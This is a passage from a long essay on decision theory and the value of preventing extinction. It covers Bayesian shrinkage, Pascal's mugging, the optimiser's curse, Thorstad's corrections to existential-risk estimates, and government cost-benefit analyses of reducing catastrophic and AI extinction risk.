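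Bayesian shrinkage applies the same idea to any uncertain estimate, by moving it towards what one would have expected without it. That earlier expectation is called a prior. Suppose the benefits of charitable projects follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which 0 stands for an average project and *σ* is the standard deviation. Someone estimates a project's benefit as *X*, with a random error whose standard deviation is *s*. The best guess is then

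*X × σ² / (σ² + s²)*

If *σ* is 10, a claim of 100 with an error of 10 shrinks to 50, while a claim of 10,000 with an error of 10,000 shrinks to about 0.01.

Karnofsky assumes that the error in a rough calculation grows in proportion to the claim. The chance that the project does no more good than average is then the same however high the figure. If the error always equals the claim, the best guess rises until the claim reaches *σ* and then falls. With a *σ* of 10, the best guess never exceeds 5. Karnofsky concludes that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than an equally baseless threat to harm 100.

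Karnofsky also criticises donors who allow a 99.99 percent chance that a calculation is worthless, then find that the remaining 0.01 percent still justifies the donation. They apply the same discount to every claim, and he thinks the discount should grow with the size of the claim.

Better evidence can make a large claim credible again. A hundred independent estimates of 100, each with an error of 100, are as informative as one estimate with an error of 10, and they raise the best guess from about 1 to 50. But separate calculations are often not independent, because they share data and assumptions. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, also by Karnofsky, therefore recommends checking a charity's account from as many angles as possible.

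All of this is compatible with using expected value. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in a comment that Karnofsky is objecting to the use of raw estimates, and that a properly adjusted estimate is the expected value calculated correctly.

### When the larger claim stays larger

The reversal depends on assuming that benefits follow a normal distribution and that errors grow as fast as claims. The table shows how changing these assumptions affects two claims. In the last row, the logarithm of the benefit follows a normal distribution, and errors multiply the true figure instead of adding to it.

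| Distribution of benefits | Typical error | A claim of 100 becomes | A claim of 10,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | As large as the claim | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | The square root of the claim | 50 | 99 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | Always 10 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Log-normal, typically within a factor of ten of 1 | A factor of ten | 38 | 376 |

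The best guess falls as the claim grows only in the first row. Ord doubted that errors grow as fast as claims. As one alternative, he suggested that they might grow with the square root of the claim, in which case the best guess levels off but never falls. The third row has the opposite fault. A benefit of 5,000 would be 500 standard deviations above the average, so anyone who received such a precise and extreme estimate should conclude that the normal distribution was wrong.

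The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a comment that a normal distribution is the wrong prior for how much good charities do. Vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich countries. In a normal distribution, the chance of a result at least seven standard deviations above the average is less than one in a hundred billion. Someone who held this prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did as much good as it did. Karnofsky agreed that the number of lives saved does not follow a normal distribution but considered a log-normal one defensible. Ord thought that even a log-normal distribution leaves too little room for extreme successes.

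Under the assumptions in the last row, the best guess is proportional to *X^b*, where *b = σ² / (σ² + s²)* and *σ* and *s* are measured in powers of ten. Dickert and colleagues use the same kind of curve for the response to victims. If *σ* and *s* are equal, *b* is 0.5, and a claim a hundred times as large justifies ten times the response. Doubt can therefore justify some of the weak responses that psychologists call errors. But doubt would justify the *b* of 0.02 in the bird study only if *s* were seven times *σ*. If programmes typically differ by a factor of ten, the shoppers would have had to think the survey's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten million.

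A distribution with still more extreme successes removes the reversal, even when the error equals the claim, if the chance that a project achieves at least *X* falls more slowly than 1/*X*. If the chance falls faster, very large claims again count for less than moderate ones, though the decline is gentler than under a normal distribution.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing among many estimates is a further reason for doubt, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The option with the highest estimate is often one that happened to be greatly overestimated, so it tends to turn out worse than estimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse.

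Suppose 100 charities each do 10 units of good. The estimates for 50 of them rest on solid evidence and have a standard error of 1, while the estimates for the other 50 rest on speculative evidence and have a standard error of 10. On average, the highest estimate in the first group will be about 12 and the highest in the second about 32. A donor who takes these estimates literally will nearly always choose a speculative charity and expect it to do about three times as much good as it does. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons between charities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

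Shrinkage can correct the curse if the donor knows roughly how much charities differ and how large the errors are. It lowers the least reliable estimates most. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the same prior applies to them, it lowers them without changing their order. The curse is therefore a reason to distrust rough estimates, but not to ignore the number of lives saved.

### A penalty for being too important

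The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, was concerned with promises much larger than the one in Bostrom's story. A common rule for setting priors halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. This reduction doesn't offset the size of every promise, because a short description can specify an enormous number. A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros. Describing a promise to save a googolplex lives takes far fewer than a googol digits, so its probability falls far more slowly than its size grows.

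The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different penalty, which Yudkowsky (2013) calls a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*. If one person decides the fate of *N* people, only about one person in *N* can be in that position. Before looking at any evidence, someone should therefore put their chance of being that person at no more than about 1/*N*. Multiplying this by *N* lives gives no more than about one life however large *N* is, so the size of the promise stops mattering.

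Yudkowsky objects that such a low prior can make a person refuse strong evidence. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky to show that he has the powers he claims. The person still insists that the mugger is lying, because no human could ever see enough to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. Yudkowsky also imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the astronomical data. If the equations imply that our descendants could number a googolplex, a colleague who applies the penalty must reject the equations.

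The penalty leads to more reasonable behaviour if the person acts on expected value. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is not. The probability that he is honest then rises from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*, and paying him is worth a billion lives in expectation. The response depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number promised. Yudkowsky is uneasy about this because the person hands over five dollars while almost certain that it will achieve nothing. He thinks someone who saw the sky open should instead ask whether their original probability was a mistake. Even so, he knew of no better proposal than to combine the leverage penalty with the one for complexity.

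The penalty need not prevent us from believing that people alive today can affect an enormous future. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion people who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of them is about 10^−68. But any particular sequence of 226 coin tosses is just as improbable, and anyone who watches the tosses believes the result. Seeing that one lives on Earth, early in its history, can be similarly strong evidence, although this is less clear if many simulated people have the same experiences.

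*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that a penalty on large promises would still permit some long-shot gambles. So the penalty is a good reason to refuse a stranger who offers no evidence, but a weaker reason to dismiss a claim that rests on known facts.

### Are we living at the most influential time?

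William MacAskill makes a related argument about our whole era. Parfit thought that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) examines the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will live. Influence here means how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount directly instead of investing it. MacAskill wrote in an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, that longtermists in the effective altruism movement generally give such a claim more than a 10 percent chance of being true.

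If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen person has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the person is in that group than if they are not. MacAskill estimates that the equivalent ratio for a well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance is about three.

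Improbable things happen whenever someone shuffles a pack of cards, since any particular order is extremely unlikely. But if the cards came out in perfect order, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the decisive moment is suspicious in the same way, because it is more likely to result from bad reasoning than to be true. People easily overrate the importance of what is happening around them. More than 2,000 years ago, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

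MacAskill also gives reasons to think that the present is unusually influential. Humanity still lives on a single planet, so one disaster could reach everyone. Economic growth is also unusually fast and cannot last. After 10,000 years of growth at even 2 percent a year, the economy would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill accepts that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years but doubts that they are alive now. The arguments about AI were still largely informal when he wrote, and AI has since advanced quickly, which could change this assessment.

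Also, not all dangers arise evenly over time. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* uses the example of asteroids, which are equally likely to strike in any century, so a person who lives for 100 of humanity's 300,000 years has a 0.03 percent chance of being alive when the largest one hits. But people were far more likely to invent new weapons in the twentieth century than in a century of the Stone Age.

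Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill has changed the question. Parfit called our time decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes a vast number of later people. If we are unsure how many people are still to come, the prior is the average of 1/*N* over the possibilities, where *N* is their number in millions. It is not 1 divided by the average *N*. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes

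*0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000*

which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

Mogensen's reply means that we cannot use a low prior based on a vast future against someone who thinks humanity may soon die out. MacAskill's argument is also mainly about when to spend resources. He recommends investing so that better-informed people can do more good later, but that plan fails if humanity goes extinct first.

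### Eight billion people or ten quadrillion

A warning about extinction from AI combines estimates of the number of lives at stake, the probability of extinction, and how much some measure would reduce that probability. A reason to doubt one of these estimates may not be a reason to doubt the others.

Counting the eight billion people alive today requires no speculative forecast. A mugger can promise any number, but nobody can honestly claim many more than eight billion living victims, and population estimates are accurate enough that shrinkage would hardly change the figure. Evidence can also easily overcome a leverage penalty of one in eight billion, since watching 33 coin tosses is enough to convince us that a sequence about as improbable as that occurred. A head of government or the chief executive of a leading AI company has ample evidence that their position is unusual.

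The size of a disaster can still be evidence about its probability, because large disasters are usually rarer than small ones. It may be reasonable to think that AI is less likely to kill everyone than to kill a tenth of humanity. But if only living people count, extinction would have to be a tenth as likely for the two dangers to deserve equal concern. A reason to think it is that much less likely would have to come from details of how AI might kill people, such as whether remote communities would survive. An AI system that could kill a tenth of humanity despite resistance might be able to kill the rest.

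Doubt about whether a measure would work is often justified, and the optimiser's curse is a reason to be especially wary of the measure with the largest estimated benefit. Suppose supporters claim that a measure would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which would save 80 million lives in expectation. An official who gives this claim a 1 percent chance of being right, and otherwise expects no effect, should still value the measure at 800,000 expected lives saved. Equal doubt about a measure against a disaster that kills a tenth as many people would lower its estimate by the same proportion, so preventing extinction would remain ten times as valuable.

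Estimates of future lives are much more doubtful. The figure of 10^16 (ten quadrillion) people depends on humanity surviving for a billion years, and estimates that include other galaxies depend on much more. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses such forecasts in a new version of the mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer. The stranger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future, and to the tiny chance that everyday actions could affect it, rather than to magic.

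The journalist Dylan Matthews criticised a similar argument about AI, that saving 10^54 future people would justify almost any effort. Matthews wrote that nobody understands the risks well enough to tell a minute reduction in them from a vastly smaller one. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, agreed that such reasoning is shaky but replied that the movement to reduce AI risk does not depend on it.

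People in this movement usually propose much higher probabilities. According to MacAskill, Ord puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with almost two thirds of it coming from AI. Such a catastrophe might not kill everyone. But even if the chance of extinction from AI were a hundredth of Ord's figure for AI, or about one in a thousand, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would be roughly eight million.

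Even the estimates of future lives are hard to dismiss entirely. A future with 10^16 people would count for more in expectation than the eight billion people alive now unless its chance were below about one in a million. If humanity has a long future, past work such as tracking dangerous asteroids was immensely valuable for its cost. A donor who rules out such value in advance must therefore conclude that humanity will almost certainly die out early or stagnate. Shulman called this reasoning the "Charity Doomsday Argument" and found it implausible that we could learn humanity's fate from intuitions about charities.

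## How much of the claimed value of preventing extinction survives corrected arithmetic?

A donor can accept that humanity may have a long future and still question the arithmetic that credits one policy with so much of it. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) questions this arithmetic without proposing a ceiling on value or a general distrust of large claims. He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones and that their value adds up, but he concludes that many published estimates of the value of preventing extinction are thousands of times too high, or worse.

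### Where the astronomical figures come from

Longtermists usually estimate the number of future people by multiplying how many people a region could support per century by how many centuries humanity might last there. The table shows estimates that Thorstad takes from Bostrom, MacAskill and Greaves, along with his recalculation of them for two constant levels of extinction risk.

| Where people live | Lives per century | Centuries | Lives if nothing goes wrong | Expected lives at 20% risk per century | Expected lives at 0.1% risk per century |
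|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^12 |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10^10 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^10 | 10^4 | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^19 | 10^8 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^25 | 10^11 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^28 |

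The claim that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives comes from Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early searches for dangerous asteroids cost about 14 cents for each life saved in expectation.

The figures for the solar system and the Milky Way stay enormous even at 20 percent risk per century, but only because Thorstad assumes that the people are spread evenly over time. That assumption is generous, because humanity has not yet settled the galaxy and, at that risk, has about a one in five billion chance of surviving another hundred centuries.

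### Surviving one century after another

Bostrom's figure requires humanity to survive ten million centuries. Thorstad distinguishes period risk, the chance of extinction in a single century, from cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at some point over many centuries. If period risk is always *r*, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries, humanity would need a period risk below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for this century is one in six, nearly 100,000 times as high.

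People alive today can affect the risk of extinction in this century and perhaps the next few, but probably not a million years from now. A policy that prevents extinction this century saves only the people who will live before something else kills everyone. Many estimates leave out this background risk.

Thorstad's main example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to remove 1 percent of the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe. They assumed that, without extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for a million years. The table uses one of their three methods for estimating the biological risk.

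| Calculation | Cost per life-year at 20% total risk per century | Cost per life-year at 1% total risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate, without background risk | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 |
| With background risk | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| With background risk, and a benefit in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

For someone who thinks total risk is 20 percent, the two corrections together make the cost per life-year 2,000 times higher. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities gain a life-year for about $100, so a donor would do better to support those charities. A government might still consider the biosecurity programme, because many governments value a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars.

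### How many people will be born?

Earth may be able to support ten billion people for millions of years, but people may choose to have too few children to keep the population that high. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. If the average falls below about two, the population will eventually shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. Lowering the risk by one in a million would then save at most 30,000 future lives and 8,000 present ones in expectation.

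Thorstad also adjusts a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity begins to settle the stars within a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. If each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before sending out settlers, expansion is 20 times slower. In Tarsney's original example, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the later risk is below about 1.3 percent per century. With slower expansion, the risk has to be below about 0.15 percent per century.

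Nobody can predict family size over thousands of years with much confidence. Mathers (2025) asked longtermists for replies in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that groups with large families will eventually make up more of the population, and that people may create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad doubts the point about families because birth rates are falling in those groups too and children often do not copy their parents' choices. He accepts that digital minds could multiply much faster than humans.

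### Why a higher risk does not make prevention more valuable

One might expect the case for preventing extinction to get stronger as the danger grows. *High risk, low reward* (2023), another of Thorstad's papers, uses a simple model based on Ord's work to show that this need not be true. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth *v* and that each carries the same extinction risk *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

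*v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r*

This is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 percent and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival secures this century, worth *v*, and the chance of a further future worth *v(1 − r)/r*, which together come to *v/r*. The policy therefore adds

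*fr × v/r = fv*

Removing a given fraction of the risk produces the same gain whether the risk is high or low. Removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk makes survival two percentage points more likely, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. Removing a tenth of a 2 percent risk makes survival only 0.2 percentage points more likely, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century.

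Pessimism about extinction risk lowers the value of reducing it by a given number of percentage points. A cut of one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk starts at 2 percent, but only a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20 percent. Removing all of this century's risk adds just one century.

However, if ten billion people live in each century, a tenth of a century still amounts to a billion lives. The model undermines the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than anything else, but not the claim that it is very important.

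The gain is larger if later centuries are more valuable than this one. Suppose a century's value grows with the square of the time that has passed. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then adds as much value as 4.5 centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent, and about 50,000 if it is 0.2 percent. Growth can therefore restore an astronomical value, but mainly for people who think the risk is low.

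### Will the danger pass?

Longtermists who consider the risk high usually reply that it will not stay high. According to the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is in unusual danger because it has invented technologies that it cannot yet manage, but the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If so, preventing extinction now would give humanity a chance of reaching a long, safe future.

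Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to *q*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds

*fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q*

The term before the plus sign covers the dangerous period and cannot exceed *fv*. The term after it is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of the safe future. The table shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk.

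| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

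Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safer unconvincing. Humanity may become wiser, but he sees no sign that it will do so fast enough to cut the risk by a factor of thousands. Rich societies may spend more on safety, but they may also keep inventing dangerous technologies. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, and a hostile AI system that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars.

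### What aligned AI would have to do

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the most important version of the hypothesis, in which advanced AI ends the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes recurring risks, such as nuclear war, from the risk of a single transition. The first superintelligent AI systems might kill everyone. But if they are aligned, meaning they reliably act as people intend, that danger may never return, and they might also protect humanity from other dangers. The reply puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent.

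Even a small probability of lasting safety can account for most of a policy's expected value. If extinction risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and one in a million per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000 centuries. Someone who gives this scenario only a 1 percent chance should still value the policy at about 160 centuries.

Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. If humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk every year, its chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 percent, the chance is about 18 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the risk is 0.01 percent.

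Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes the same point with larger numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The blogger allows only a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is possible and a 10 percent chance that nothing else would kill humanity first. Together, these make prevention a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future might contain 10^52 people. But relying on so large a number raises the problem of fanaticism again, and the figure of 160 centuries does not depend on such a number.

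In an interview quoted in the discussion that Mathers started, Thorstad answers that the case for longtermism can survive each concession alone but perhaps not all of them together. Someone might divide an estimate by 100 million to allow for doubts about population, then by a billion for doubts about the time of perils. He also suspects that estimates that omit three important factors omit others too. Mathers points out that the missing factors could also make the future more valuable.

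The AI version of the reply depends on broad and permanent protection. If the risk returned to 20 percent in one century out of every hundred, the safe future would be worth about 500 centuries even with no risk in the other centuries, and the policy would be worth about eight. An aligned system would also have to stop anyone from building a dangerous one, perhaps by keeping a lasting advantage over all competitors. Many people would consider that much power dangerous in itself. A safety technique could therefore have enormous value if it helps make such protection possible, but it gains only about a century if all it does is delay a disaster by that long.

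### Would humanity recover from a smaller disaster?

Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. His argument assumes that after the smaller war, the population would eventually be as large as if the war had never happened. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023; published in 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*) tests this assumption against three standard population models.

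They define a disaster's long-term value ratio as the percentage of all present and future lives lost, divided by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction, the ratio is 100/100, or 1. If a disaster kills 10 percent of people alive but the population recovers, so that only 1 percent of all present and future lives are lost, the ratio is 1/10, or 0.1.

| What determines family size | Effect of a disaster that kills people but spares land and machinery | Ratio |
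|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Families stay the same size, so the population never catches up | 1 |
| Natural resources | Survivors have more land each and larger families, so the population recovers | Below 1 |
| Income and the cost of parents' time | Higher wages make children more affordable but make time spent on them more costly | Above 1 if more than about 13% of people die |

If a war destroyed half of humanity and half of everything people use to produce goods, each survivor would have as much to work with as before. Alexandrie notes in a summary of the chapter that none of the models predicts a recovery in that case.

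Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments already divide their prevention budgets so that an extra dollar saves the same number of living people whichever disaster it helps to prevent. A donor who cares about all generations should then choose the disaster whose prevention does the most good across generations for each living person saved, which need not be extinction. They also describe combining malaria nets with investment, at a cost of about $45,000 for each person saved. If their economic model held forever, this combination would do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as biosecurity does according to one published estimate. They warn against taking that figure literally.

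The assumption about governments is doubtful for AI, since officials may have done too little about the risk even if only the interests of people alive today count. The same safety measure may also help prevent both extinction and smaller disasters. But even if Alexandrie and Eden are right about everything, their argument does not support a weak response to numbers. A ratio of 1 means that a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity causes the loss of a tenth of all present and future lives, so extinction is ten times as bad. Money spent on preventing the smaller disaster does equal good only because each dollar reduces its probability ten times as much.

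### How much worse is extinction than losing a tenth of humanity?

Suppose one AI disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, and another would kill a tenth of them, after which the population would fully recover. How much worse the first would be depends on how many later lives extinction would prevent.

| Later lives prevented by extinction | Extinction compared with losing a tenth |
|---|---|
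| 10^16 | 12.5 million times as bad |
| 40 billion | 60 times as bad |
| 20 billion | 35 times as bad |
| None | 10 times as bad |

Correcting the arithmetic can justify a much weaker response to claims about the far future. Someone may be right to respond to a policy that would save 100 million lives in expectation as if it would save a few hundred, if nearly all of those people would live millions of years from now. But the corrections change only the estimate of how many people will live later, so they don't justify treating eight billion deaths as only slightly worse than 800 million, or offering the same amount of money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

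Governments may be able to justify spending on prevention without appealing to the far future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. *High risk, low reward* allows that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

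## What is reducing AI extinction risk worth if only people alive today count?

A government can count only people alive today and still put a value on preventing extinction. Several defences of a weak response to numbers apply only to the far future or to minute probabilities: that later generations add little value, that there will be few of them, or that nobody should stake much on a one-in-a-billion chance. None of these is a reason to discount the eight billion people already alive, or to ignore a cut in risk as large as those that officials routinely put a monetary value on.

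### What governments pay to prevent one death

Officials usually price safety by the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, even though none of them would sell their own life for that amount.

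American agencies infer the figure mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to rely on surveys. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

At $10 million each, lowering the risk of death for 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, by 0.1 percentage points is worth

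*330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.3 trillion*

The policy saves 330,000 lives in expectation and is worth $10,000 to each person. The result depends on how large the risk was and how much of it the policy removes.

| Original risk | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A tenth | 3.3 million | $33 trillion |
| 1% | A tenth | 330,000 | $3.3 trillion |
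| 0.1% | A tenth | 33,000 | $330 billion |
| 0.1% | A hundredth | 3,300 | $33 billion |
| One in a million | A tenth | 33 | $330 million |

The figure in the top row is too high to take literally, because it comes to $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk cannot pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, at least not all at once.

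Weak responses to quantity also make it hard to calculate the value of a statistical life from surveys. In the survey about chlorinated water, the smallest risk would give a value about 150 times as high as the largest risk would. Wages are a better guide because workers actually accept the jobs, although they may misjudge the danger.

### A budget for catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of at least 17 percent over the next century. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

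They propose measures including vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation for the United States is deliberately cautious.

1. The measures save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, since a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people.
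2. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and officials discount it by 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
4. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

Even the last figure exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider other assumptions more realistic: a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent. On these assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

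The weakest step is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. But even on the strictest figures, the plan's benefits still cover its cost if the true reduction is about 0.08 points.

AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion of the budget. On the same strict figures, that money is well spent if it lowers the risk of human extinction by slightly more than one in 100,000. Someone who rejects adding up small individual claims could still object, but agencies add up risks of about this size when they regulate traffic or pollution.

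Counting only one country's living residents also leaves out benefits to people elsewhere, which their governments might help pay for. On the cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. The method does little to justify refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because almost nobody alive today would benefit. Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for refuges only to the extent that present citizens want to help later generations. They still expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to lower existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, which voters would reject as too expensive.

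### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Some ways of lowering the risk would slow AI down, so people alive today might miss out on higher incomes and better medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how large an extinction risk those gains could justify.

In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by *g* a year but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone in each year of use. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

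*δ × v < g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. In the United States *v* is about 6, because economists value a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. If *g* is 10 percent and *δ* is 1 percent, the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when *v* reaches 10.

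How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by a number *γ*. If *γ* is 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no ceiling. People should then use AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If *γ* is 2, wellbeing is

*u = 7 − 1/c*

where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Wellbeing is now 6 and can never pass 7. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not start at all, whichever of these values *γ* has.

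In a second model, the risk comes only once, when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| What AI brings if it does not kill everyone | *γ* just above 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
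| Growth of 10% a year, and half the yearly death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption, and half the yearly death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Unlimited consumption raises wellbeing from 6 to 7. If incomes would otherwise stand still, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − *δ*) × 7 is greater than 6, which holds for any risk *δ* below one in seven, or about 14.3 percent. But incomes would rise anyway, which halves the advantage of the gamble and so halves the threshold to 7.1 percent.

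A limit on how much a person can gain from wealth therefore makes preventing extinction more important, while a limit on the value of a population does not.

The thresholds rise steeply when AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the prospect of living twice as long is a reason to accept a considerable risk of dying now. The model includes later generations, but the thresholds are the same if nobody else is ever born and people discount their own future by 1 percent a year.

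These figures compare using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would halve that number, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. If that delay cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, it would save 40 million lives in expectation. The case for delay is even stronger if we count years of life, since many of the 30 million would be old and extinction would kill children too. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds the possibility of a pause to Jones's model and allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

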